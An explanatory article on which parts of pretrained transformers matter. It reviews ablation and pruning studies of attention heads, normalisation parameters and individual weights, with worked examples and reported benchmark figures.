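# Which components of pretrained transformers carry essential function: evidence from ablation and pruning

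## The parts of a transformer and what it means to remove one

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models. A transformer takes in text and assigns probabilities to candidates for the next word or, in some models, for a missing word. Pretraining on a large body of text sets its weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) by which the network multiplies the values passing through it. To find out which weights matter, researchers remove some from the pretrained model and measure how much worse its predictions become.

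Removing about half of a model's weights can do less damage than removing a single one. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed half of the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-65B, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, without retraining it. Those layers hold about 99% of the model, so this removed about 32 billion weights. Mean accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 66.97% to 66.67%. The smaller LLaMA-7B lost more, falling from 59.99% to 54.21%, but it still worked. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in LLaMA-7B to zero. Its accuracy on their own set of benchmarks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, roughly what guessing would give, and it produced gibberish.

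Part of the gap comes from how the two groups chose weights. Sun and colleagues scored each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, and removed those with the lowest scores. Yu and colleagues searched for a weight with outsized influence. Not every model seems to have one, since *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports models in which zeroing the largest weights has no effect. It still isn't obvious why a network that can lose half its weights should depend on a single one. Similarly, in *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had already disrupted BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, by disabling less than 0.0001% of its weights.

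### One token's path through the network

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table then gives each token a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the network. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, uses 2,560 numbers per token. Each position in the vector is called a dimension (some papers say channel or feature).

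The vector passes through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-4B. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. A block doesn't replace the vector. It computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, block $i$ does this:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + F_i(x_i)$$

The running total $x$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: at any depth it is just the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. This matters a great deal for removal experiments. Delete block $i$ and its term drops out of the sum, so that $x_{i+1} = x_i$, while everything that earlier blocks contributed carries on to the later ones. (The later blocks do receive a changed input, so their own outputs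 shift as well.)

The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the steps for Meta's Llama models, whose design Qwen and many other open models largely follow. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than the original vector. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, and divides by the square root of the key's length. A softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to one:

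$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right)$$

Here $M$ is a mask that blocks later tokens. The head averages the values using these weights, and an output matrix maps the average back to full length. Because the weights must sum to one, a head always attends somewhere, even when no earlier token is useful.

Textbooks usually describe attention as stacking the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. One can therefore delete a single head without changing the others in the same layer. Qwen3-4B has 32 heads per layer and 1,152 in total.

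The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In Llama-type models it has three matrices:

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h)\big)$$

The gate and up matrices each expand the vector $h$ into a longer one, with 9,728 entries in Qwen3-4B. SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The down-projection matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ brings the result back to 2,560 numbers. Its weight in row $k$ and column $i$ sets how strongly intermediate entry $i$ feeds into dimension $k$ of the residual stream. Each layer of Qwen3-4B has about 25 million of these weights. The weight that Yu and colleagues zeroed in Llama-7B is in the down-projection matrix of an early layer.

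After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Normalisation

Adding dozens of block outputs together can make the numbers in the stream very large or very uneven. Transformers keep this in check with normalisation steps. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version that BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 use, LayerNorm. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries,

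$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k v_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (v_k-\mu)^2}$$

The scale $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned, with one value of each per dimension. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

Take the vector (1, 2, 3, 10). Its mean is 4, and subtracting the mean leaves (−3, −2, −1, 6). The squares of these numbers add up to 50, so their average is 12.5, and the square root of 12.5 is about 3.54. Dividing by 3.54 gives (−0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70), which is the output of layer normalization when every scale is 1 and every bias is 0. Setting the scale and bias of the fourth dimension to zero changes the output to (−0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 0), and the fourth dimension will be 0 for every token, whatever the input. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled dimensions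 of BERT this way.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that subtracting the mean contributes little, and dropped it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v}{\mathrm{RMS}(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(v) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k v_k^2}$$

For (1, 2, 3, 10), the root mean square is about 5.34, and dividing by it gives (0.19, 0.37, 0.56, 1.87). The two methods agree exactly when the mean is zero. Llama models use RMSNorm.

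Normalisation also means that removing a component does more than subtract its term from a sum. Suppose a head contributed 7 of the 10 in the last position. Deleting that head leaves the vector (1, 2, 3, 3), which LayerNorm turns into (−1.51, −0.30, 0.90, 0.90). Only one input changed, but all four outputs are different, and the third has changed sign.

Designers have put the normalisation step in different places:

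```
Post-norm (BERT):         stream → block → add to stream → NORMALISE → stream
Pre-norm (GPT-2, Llama):  stream → NORMALISE a copy → block → add to stream → stream
```

Post-norm computes $\mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x))$, and pre-norm computes $x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$. The original transformer was post-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, traced its instability early in training to large gradients near the output layer and showed that pre-norm avoids them. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that modern transformers have replaced post-norm with other arrangements, commonly pre-norm. Some recent models normalise a block's output as well as its input, computing $x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) named this arrangement in *Peri-LN* and list Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 among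 the models that use it.

The placement of normalisation changes the effect of disabling one of its parameters. In a post-norm model the normalised vector is the stream, so zeroing one dimension's scale and bias sets that dimension to zero in the stream until a later block adds something to it. In a pre-norm model the same edit zeroes the dimension only in the input to the next block, and the stream keeps the old value. Pre-norm also doesn't normalise the stream itself, so if a block adds a huge number to some dimension, the number stays there unless a later block cancels it.

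### Pruning and ablation

Pruning means searching for parts of a model that it can do without and deleting them, usually to make the model smaller or faster while trying to keep its performance. Ablation means disabling a part, often one chosen in advance, to see how the model's behaviour changes and try to learn what the part does. Both can involve the same operation, and people also use pruning for analysis.

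Unstructured removal sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix. Structured removal takes out whole units, and *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) divides it into width pruning (rows and columns of the matrices), depth pruning (blocks or whole layers) and head pruning. A matrix half full of scattered zeros is still the same size, and ordinary hardware multiplies it hardly any faster, whereas deleting a layer saves all the memory and time that layer used. In many recent models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, several query heads share one key and one value, so *Prune, Update and Trim* has to remove these heads as a group.

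To remove a component's output rather than a weight, the experimenter has to put something in its place. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of texts; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Resample ablation replaces it with the same component's output on another input. If a head adds 7 to one dimension on the current sentence, 5 on average, and 4 on another sentence picked at random, the three methods replace the 7 with 0, 5 and 4 respectively.

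Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which for a whole head or block amounts to deleting it. Li and Subramani note that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. If a head adds about 5 to a dimension on every input, later blocks have been trained with that 5 present and may never have received a value near zero there. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The choice of method can therefore change how important a component appears, sometimes by a lot. For example, a head that acts as a constant offset could look vital under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. Both results would be valid, because zero ablation tests for the head's presence and mean ablation tests for the information it carries about the particular text.

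### Measuring the damage

Benchmark accuracy is easy to grasp, but it is coarse, and it bottoms out at the level of guessing instead of at zero. Most removal experiments also report how well the model predicts ordinary text. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\text{correct token}_t)$$

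Perplexity is $e^L$, and lower is better for both $L$ and perplexity. A model that spread its probability evenly over $N$ tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of exactly $N$, so perplexity is loosely the number of equally likely candidates for the correct token.

The intact Llama-7B has a perplexity of 5.67 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, which corresponds to a loss of ln 5.67, or about 1.74. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports a perplexity of 7.26, a loss of 1.98, after half of the model's linear-layer weights are removed by the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1,211, a loss of 7.10, after zeroing a single weight. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so it makes large damage look larger, and comparing numbers across papers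 requires checking which measure each one uses. Both measures also depend on the text and the tokenizer.

### Three questions about an essential part

A part of a model can be essential in several senses, and an experiment that settles whether it is essential in one sense may leave the others unresolved.

The most direct test is to remove the part from the trained model, change nothing else and measure the loss. If the loss rises sharply, the remaining weights depend on the part. This doesn't necessarily mean the part does anything sophisticated. Training adjusted all the weights together, so the others may just have adapted to an arbitrary value.

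Another test is whether the damaged model can recover after a repair, such as training it a little further or fitting a linear map to replace the missing part. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the same LayerNorm parameters in BERT before fine-tuning (training for a specific task) and, separately, after it. When they disabled the parameters before fine-tuning, the remaining weights had a chance to adjust. A part that appears essential without repair may not be essential after repair, if other weights can take over its job. What counts as repair is partly a matter of judgement. A few passes over a small dataset would count, but training for as long as the original pretraining would in effect produce a new model.

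The last question is whether a model trained without the part from the beginning could do as well. This question is about the design rather than a particular set of trained weights, and answering it requires training another model, which is expensive at current sizes. For example, Llama models were trained without mean subtraction in normalisation, and they evidently work. But GPT-2 was trained with mean subtraction, so Llama's success doesn't show what would happen if someone removed it from the trained GPT-2.

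## Removing attention heads

Attention heads are easy to remove one by one, because each adds its own term to the residual stream. In 2019 two groups, working separately, found that trained transformers could lose many of them with little harm. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask variable $\xi_h$:

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_h \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$$

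When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the model is unchanged. Setting one to 0 is a zero ablation of the corresponding head. The group didn't retrain the model afterwards, so their results apply to the model as originally trained.

The experiments used two models. The first translates English into French. Its encoder reads the English sentence and its decoder writes the French one, so it has three kinds of attention: within the English sentence (encoder self-attention), within the French written so far (decoder self-attention), and from the French back to the English (encoder-decoder attention). Each kind has 6 layers of 16 heads, or 96 heads. The second model is BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

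### One head, then one layer

Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 encoder self-attention heads from a translation model, one at a time. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one. Only 8 removals changed the score significantly (p < 0.01), and 4 of those improved it. No single removal lowered the score by more than 0.53. With 96 tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so a few heads seem to have a real but small effect.

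A harsher test was to remove every head in a layer except the best one. In BERT, this made no significant difference in any of the 12 layers, and the largest loss was 0.96% in accuracy. Most of the translator's layers could also be reduced to one head with little loss, but doing this to the last encoder-decoder layer lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. These numbers slightly understate the damage, because the group picked the best head using the same sentences on which they scored it. When they picked the head on one test set and scored it on another, the drop was significant for half of the translator's layers. Most of those drops were below 1 BLEU, but the drop for the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89.

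The decoder gets information about the English sentence only through encoder-decoder attention, so it makes sense that damage there is serious. But this doesn't explain why the last layer needs several heads when the first four encoder-decoder layers lost almost no performance with one.

### Choosing which heads to remove together

Removing heads from the whole model at once requires a way to choose them. BERT-base has 144 heads and therefore $2^{144}$ possible subsets, too many to try. Michel and colleagues instead ranked the heads by a gradient-based score that takes little compute to calculate.

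To derive it, treat $\xi_h$ as a number that can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. The loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ on a text $x$ then has a derivative with respect to $\xi_h$, and a straight-line approximation gives the effect of removing the head:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)\big|_{\xi_h=0} - \mathcal{L}(x)\big|_{\xi_h=1} \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

Since $\xi_h$ only multiplies the head's output, the chain rule turns the derivative into a dot product. The importance score is the average of its absolute value over texts $x$ from the data:

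$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

A head scores highly if its output is large and points in a direction the loss is sensitive to. One forward and one backward pass per batch of text give the derivatives for all heads, whereas removing heads one at a time requires a full evaluation for each.

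The absolute value matters because a head can help on some texts and hurt on others. Suppose removing a head would raise the loss by 0.5 on half of the texts and lower it by 0.5 on the rest. The signed average is zero, and the head looks irrelevant even though it affects every prediction. With the absolute value, it scores 0.5. (The price is that $I_h$ measures influence and not benefit. A head that consistently makes predictions worse also gets a high score, and stays in.)

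Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell noticeably, and beyond that it fell sharply. The limit also depended on the task. BERT models fine-tuned for three other tasks could lose 50% or 60% of their heads.

When the group instead ordered the heads by how much removing each one on its own had changed the score, the pruned models did worse. One weakness of that ordering is that it can't detect duplicates. Suppose two heads both carry the same information from the subject of a sentence to its verb. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score, because the other still carries the information. Both therefore look useless, and a procedure that prunes by these scores removes both and loses the information.

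The gradient score partly shares this weakness because it also measures each head with the others in place. Its advantage probably has more to do with noise. Most of the differences from removing one head at a time were about 0.1 BLEU or less, which is too small to rank heads reliably, and effects in opposite directions cancel out within each difference.

More recent work on large language models supports the concern about scoring heads one at a time. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) put a gate with a value between 0 and 1 on every head of four Llama 3 models and trained only the gates to improve predictions on a task. They then fitted the gates twice more, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to close, interferes if its gate stays closed under pressure to open,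 and makes no difference if its gate follows the pressure both times.

By this test, about 26% of heads helped with syntax questions and 53% with mathematics, but the heads that helped changed from run to run. Across ten runs with different random seeds, 84% of heads helped or interfered at least once, while fewer than 2% helped with syntax in all ten. The 84% figure rests on a generous criterion, and some of the variation may be noise in the fitting. Still, Nam and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. If so, whether a given head is necessary depends on which others remain.

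### Specialised heads, and pruning with fine-tuning

In the other 2019 study, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues let the model adjust to the removal of heads. They used smaller translation models with 48 encoder heads. They first looked for heads with recognisable functions and found three kinds. Positional heads put their strongest attention on a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for linking an object to its verb was right 84% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common distance. The third kind was a single head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

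To find out whether the remaining heads mattered, they put a gate $g_h$ on each head and added a penalty to the training loss. Ideally the penalty would count the open gates, but a count has no useful gradient. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random during training, with some probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the expected number of gates that weren't:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

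A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Training started from the finished translation model and updated the encoder's weights along with the gates. The decoder stayed fixed so it couldn't compensate for pruned encoder heads. By the end, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so the group could delete the closed heads.

On English-Russian news data, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model, and on subtitles, 4 were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. Positional and syntactic heads were the last to be pruned. With 17 heads left, all the identified roles were still present. With fewer, the roles began to merge, and some positional heads started tracking syntax as well. Because fine-tuning can change what the surviving heads do, the pruned model may not show how the original model worked.

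Voita and colleagues removed a much larger share of heads than Michel and colleagues did, but the two results are compatible. Voita and colleagues fine-tuned the model as they pruned and, in these experiments, removed heads only from encoder self-attention, which was the most expendable of the three kinds of attention. Michel and colleagues pruned all three kinds without retraining the model.

Voita and colleagues also trained small models from scratch. The full news translation model, with 144 heads across all attention types, scored 29.6 BLEU, and pruning it to 26 heads lowered the score to 28.90. A new model with the same 26 heads in the same places, trained from random weights, scored 28.41, slightly below the pruned model. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn the important roles when a model starts with few heads.

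Michel and colleagues pruned a small translation model at different points in its training. After one or two passes through the data, the damage grew in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score, so redundancy developed during training. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model of attention. If the data contain $F$ hidden features and a layer has $H$ heads, about $H - F$ heads can be removed without much loss, because one head per feature is enough. Nobody knows $F$ for a real language model, so the formula can't yet predict how many heads one could remove.

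### Spare heads in current language models

Large language models have spare heads too, but which ones are spare depends on the input. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, studied 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Their best method zeroed the heads whose outputs were small compared with others in the same layer, selecting them separately for each input. Some of these heads mostly attend to a sink token, often the first in the text. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, within 1% of the original.

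This does not mean that 12% of heads could be deleted permanently. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite a head in Llama-2-7B whose removal leaves the loss unchanged on Wikipedia text but not on text from GitHub, so measuring the loss only on Wikipedia would wrongly suggest that the head can be deleted.

### Heads that copy patterns

Induction heads are the best-known attention heads with a specific function. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr" again, an induction head at the second "Dr" attends to "Okafor", the token that followed the first "Dr", and raises the probability that the model predicts "Okafor" next. Researchers long regarded these heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt without changing its weights.

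In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs summarize the task shown by a prompt's examples, such as "give the opposite word". They found induction heads by feeding each model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and measuring how much each head attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. They found function-vector heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples to obscure the task, inserting one head's average output from unshuffled prompts, and measuring how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

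Yin and Steinhardt then used mean ablation on up to 20% of the heads in 12 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt more than removing random heads did. But some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

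Earlier researchers had mostly measured in-context learning differently, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. So the two groups of heads support different abilities, both of which had been called in-context learning.

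Induction heads can be indispensable on tasks that consist almost entirely of repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. A single induction head seems to matter much less. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing one from Llama-3.1-8B barely affected its performance on inputs with a pattern, and removing three improved it on some tasks.

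How much a model relies on these heads also depends on how it was trained. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained two 36-layer models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary model, and the other started with 4 layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. In both, as in Yin and Steinhardt's models, function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, and induction heads mattered more for the fall in loss over the course of a text. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads, performance fell more in the grown model than in the ordinary one on both measures.

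### Heads that retrieve facts from context

A retrieval head finds a piece of information far back in the text and copies it into the answer. According to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), retrieval heads respond to what a question asks for, unlike induction heads, which respond to a repeated token.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, located retrieval heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence, such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head gets credit for a word of the answer if its strongest attention falls on that word in the hidden sentence as the model writes it. The head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies in this way. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

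"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" reports the effect of masking retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the context. Masking about 50 of the strongest, or about 5% of all heads, lowered every tested model's score below 50 on a new set of needle tests, in which a model must find a sentence placed in a long text. Masking the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect. With the retrieval heads masked, the models still wrote fluently but made up an answer. When fewer were masked, the remaining weaker heads recovered only part of the sentence, such as the advice to eat a sandwich but not the advice to sit in a park.

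Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on exam and maths questions. Masking retrieval heads barely affected the model's performance when it answered immediately, but hurt performance when it reasoned step by step, probably because it then has to keep using information from the question and its own earlier steps. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen and Gemma models that reason step by step while counting items in a long text. Masking the retrieval heads did more damage than masking the same number of heads from the same layers. This is a stricter control than choosing random heads from any layer, because it rules out the possibility that those layers are simply fragile.

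*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out, however, that the retrieval score counts only literal copying, so it may miss heads that find a relevant passage for the model to paraphrase or reason about. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a head plays no part in retrieval.

### Dispensable on average, necessary for one ability

The clearest example of a head that matters for one ability and almost nothing else comes from *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025). They deleted layers one at a time from the end of Llama-3.1-8B. Its scores on tests of general knowledge fell steadily, but its MMLU score stayed stable until they deleted one particular layer, when it dropped sharply. They then kept that layer and everything before it, and removed all but one attention head from each of the last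 two remaining layers. This model still scored 66.3% on MMLU and 39.1% on the knowledge tests. Removing either of the two heads reduced the MMLU score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but left the knowledge score at 39.2%.

The results differ because MMLU requires the model to output the letter of the right option, while the knowledge tests compare the probabilities it assigns to the full answers. One of the two heads gathers the content of each option into the line break at the end of that option. The other, a layer later, attends from the end of the prompt to the line break of the right option, which lets the model produce that option's letter. Without either head, the model can't use its knowledge to choose a letter.

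The stripped model had no other heads in those two layers that could have compensated. Removing the same heads from the complete Llama-3.1-8B weakens the ability but doesn't eliminate it. When Bick and colleagues tested the model on looking up a value in a list of 20 pairs, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gathering head and to 62% without the other one. Some models also have backup heads, whose effect grows when another head is removed, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the removed head contributed little.

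Bick and colleagues ranked the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how much removing each one hurt the list task, then disabled the top ones. Disabling more of these heads in the complete model brought back the contrast. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems.

| Heads disabled | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Knowledge tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 21.7 | 67.1 |
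| 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 64.8 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 64.4 |

Disabling 20 heads, or 2% of the total, lowered the model's GSM8K score by about two thirds but its score on the knowledge tests by only 3.7 points. Whether these heads look essential can also depend on the format of the test. Bick and colleagues gave the same model a set of science questions in two formats. When they compared the probabilities of the full answers, disabling 20 heads lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 47.3%. When the model had to write its answer in a conversation, disabling the same heads lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 49.3%.

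## Removing large numbers of individual weights

LLaMA-7B has about 7 billion weights. Testing the removal of each one separately, at one second per test, would take more than 200 years. Pruning methods therefore calculate a score for every weight and delete the ones with the lowest scores.

### How to score a weight

The simplest score is the weight's absolute value, or magnitude. A weight multiplies its input, so deleting a weight close to zero should change the output little.

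This ignores how sensitive the model is to each weight. Optimal Brain Damage, a method that Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced in 1989, estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight were zero. At the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the estimate depends on the curvature:

$$\mathcal{L}(w_i = 0) - \mathcal{L}(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,H_{ii}\,w_i^2$$

$H_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight $i$. A small weight can get a high score if the loss curves steeply in its direction. The formula ignores interactions between weights. A successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, includes these interactions and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. But for 7 billion weights, the table of interactions would have about 50 billion billion entries.

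Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made the calculation feasible by handling one weight matrix at a time. Instead of protecting the model's loss, they tried to keep each matrix's output the same on a sample of text. If $X$ holds the inputs to the matrix, with one column per token, the curvature for each row of weights depends only on $H = XX^\top$, which all rows share. Deleting weight $m$ from a row, with the best possible adjustment $\delta$ of the others, causes an error of

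$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad \delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}$$

For example, suppose two inputs are nearly always equal and their weights are 0.5 and 0.3. Deleting the 0.3 and raising the 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the output almost unchanged. To reduce computation, SparseGPT works through the matrix from left to right and adjusts only weights it hasn't reached yet. It can prune a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one GPU.

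The method that Sun and colleagues used on the LLaMA models, called Wanda, is simpler still. It scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$, the input norm, is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over all tokens in the sample. If one ignores the interactions between inputs, SparseGPT's error $\varepsilon$ reduces to the square of this score. Wanda also has a direct meaning, because $S_{ij}$ is exactly how far output $i$ moves over the sample when that one weight disappears and nothing else changes.

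Consider a weight of 0.5 with an input norm of 1, and a weight of 0.1 with an input norm of 20.

| Weight | Input norm | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.1, while Wanda deletes the weight of 0.5. Wanda's choice is better here because deleting the 0.1 weight would change the output four times as much.

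Such cases matter in large language models because a few dimensions have values about 100 times larger than the rest. Removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights by magnitude raised its perplexity from about 5.7 to 17.29, while Wanda raised it to 7.26 and SparseGPT to 7.22. Sun and colleagues also compared only weights that share an input. These weights have the same input norm, so magnitude and Wanda rank them identically, and both gave a perplexity of 8.86. Most of the harm from magnitude pruning therefore came from comparing weights whose inputs differ in scale.

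The contrast is even larger in OPT, an older family of Meta models. Frantar and Alistarh removed half of the weights in the linear layers, without any fine-tuning, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2:

| OPT model | Intact | Half removed by magnitude | Half removed by SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 |
| 2.7 billion | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 |
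| 175 billion | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 |

With SparseGPT, larger models lost less accuracy, and the largest, with 175 billion weights, improved slightly, though Frantar and Alistarh think the improvement is specific to this dataset. With magnitude pruning, that model could lose only about 10% of its weights before its accuracy suffered. A claim such as "half of the weights are redundant" therefore applies only to a particular model and a particular method of choosing which weights to remove.

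The pattern of deletions also affects performance. Some GPUs can multiply by a matrix faster if every group of four consecutive weights contains two zeros. This pattern also removes half of the weights, but it restricts which ones Wanda can remove, and LLaMA-7B's perplexity rises to 11.53, compared with 7.26 without the restriction.

### BERT and the lottery tickets

Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, removed between 0% and 90% of BERT's weights, starting with those smallest in magnitude. They then continued pretraining and fine-tuned the model on five language tasks. Removing 30–40% of the weights did not affect the pretraining loss or performance on any of the tasks, but removing more reduced performance.

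To test whether the heavily pruned models had lost information or were now too small to learn the tasks, Gordon and colleagues repeated the experiment but let the zeroed weights change again during fine-tuning. This restored the model's capacity but not the information the weights had stored. With 40% to 60% of weights pruned, these models did no better than the ones whose weights stayed at zero, so lost information explains most of the damage. At 70% and above, restoring capacity helped somewhat. The lost information also mattered more for some tasks than others. Pruning an extra 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by about one point on recognising duplicate questions (QQP) but by ten points on judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA).

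Two other groups tested the lottery ticket hypothesis on BERT. It holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that, trained on its own from the same starting weights, performs as well as the full network. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, searched for such subnetworks by fine-tuning BERT on a task, deleting the 10% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, resetting the rest to their pretrained values, and repeating. They found subnetworks that matched the full model with 40% to 90% of the weights removed, depending on the task.

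The QQP result is good evidence that 90% of the weights can be removed, since the subnetwork scored 90.0 and the full model 90.2. WNLI, the other task with 90% removed, provides little evidence because the full model scored 54.9%, no better than always giving the most common answer.

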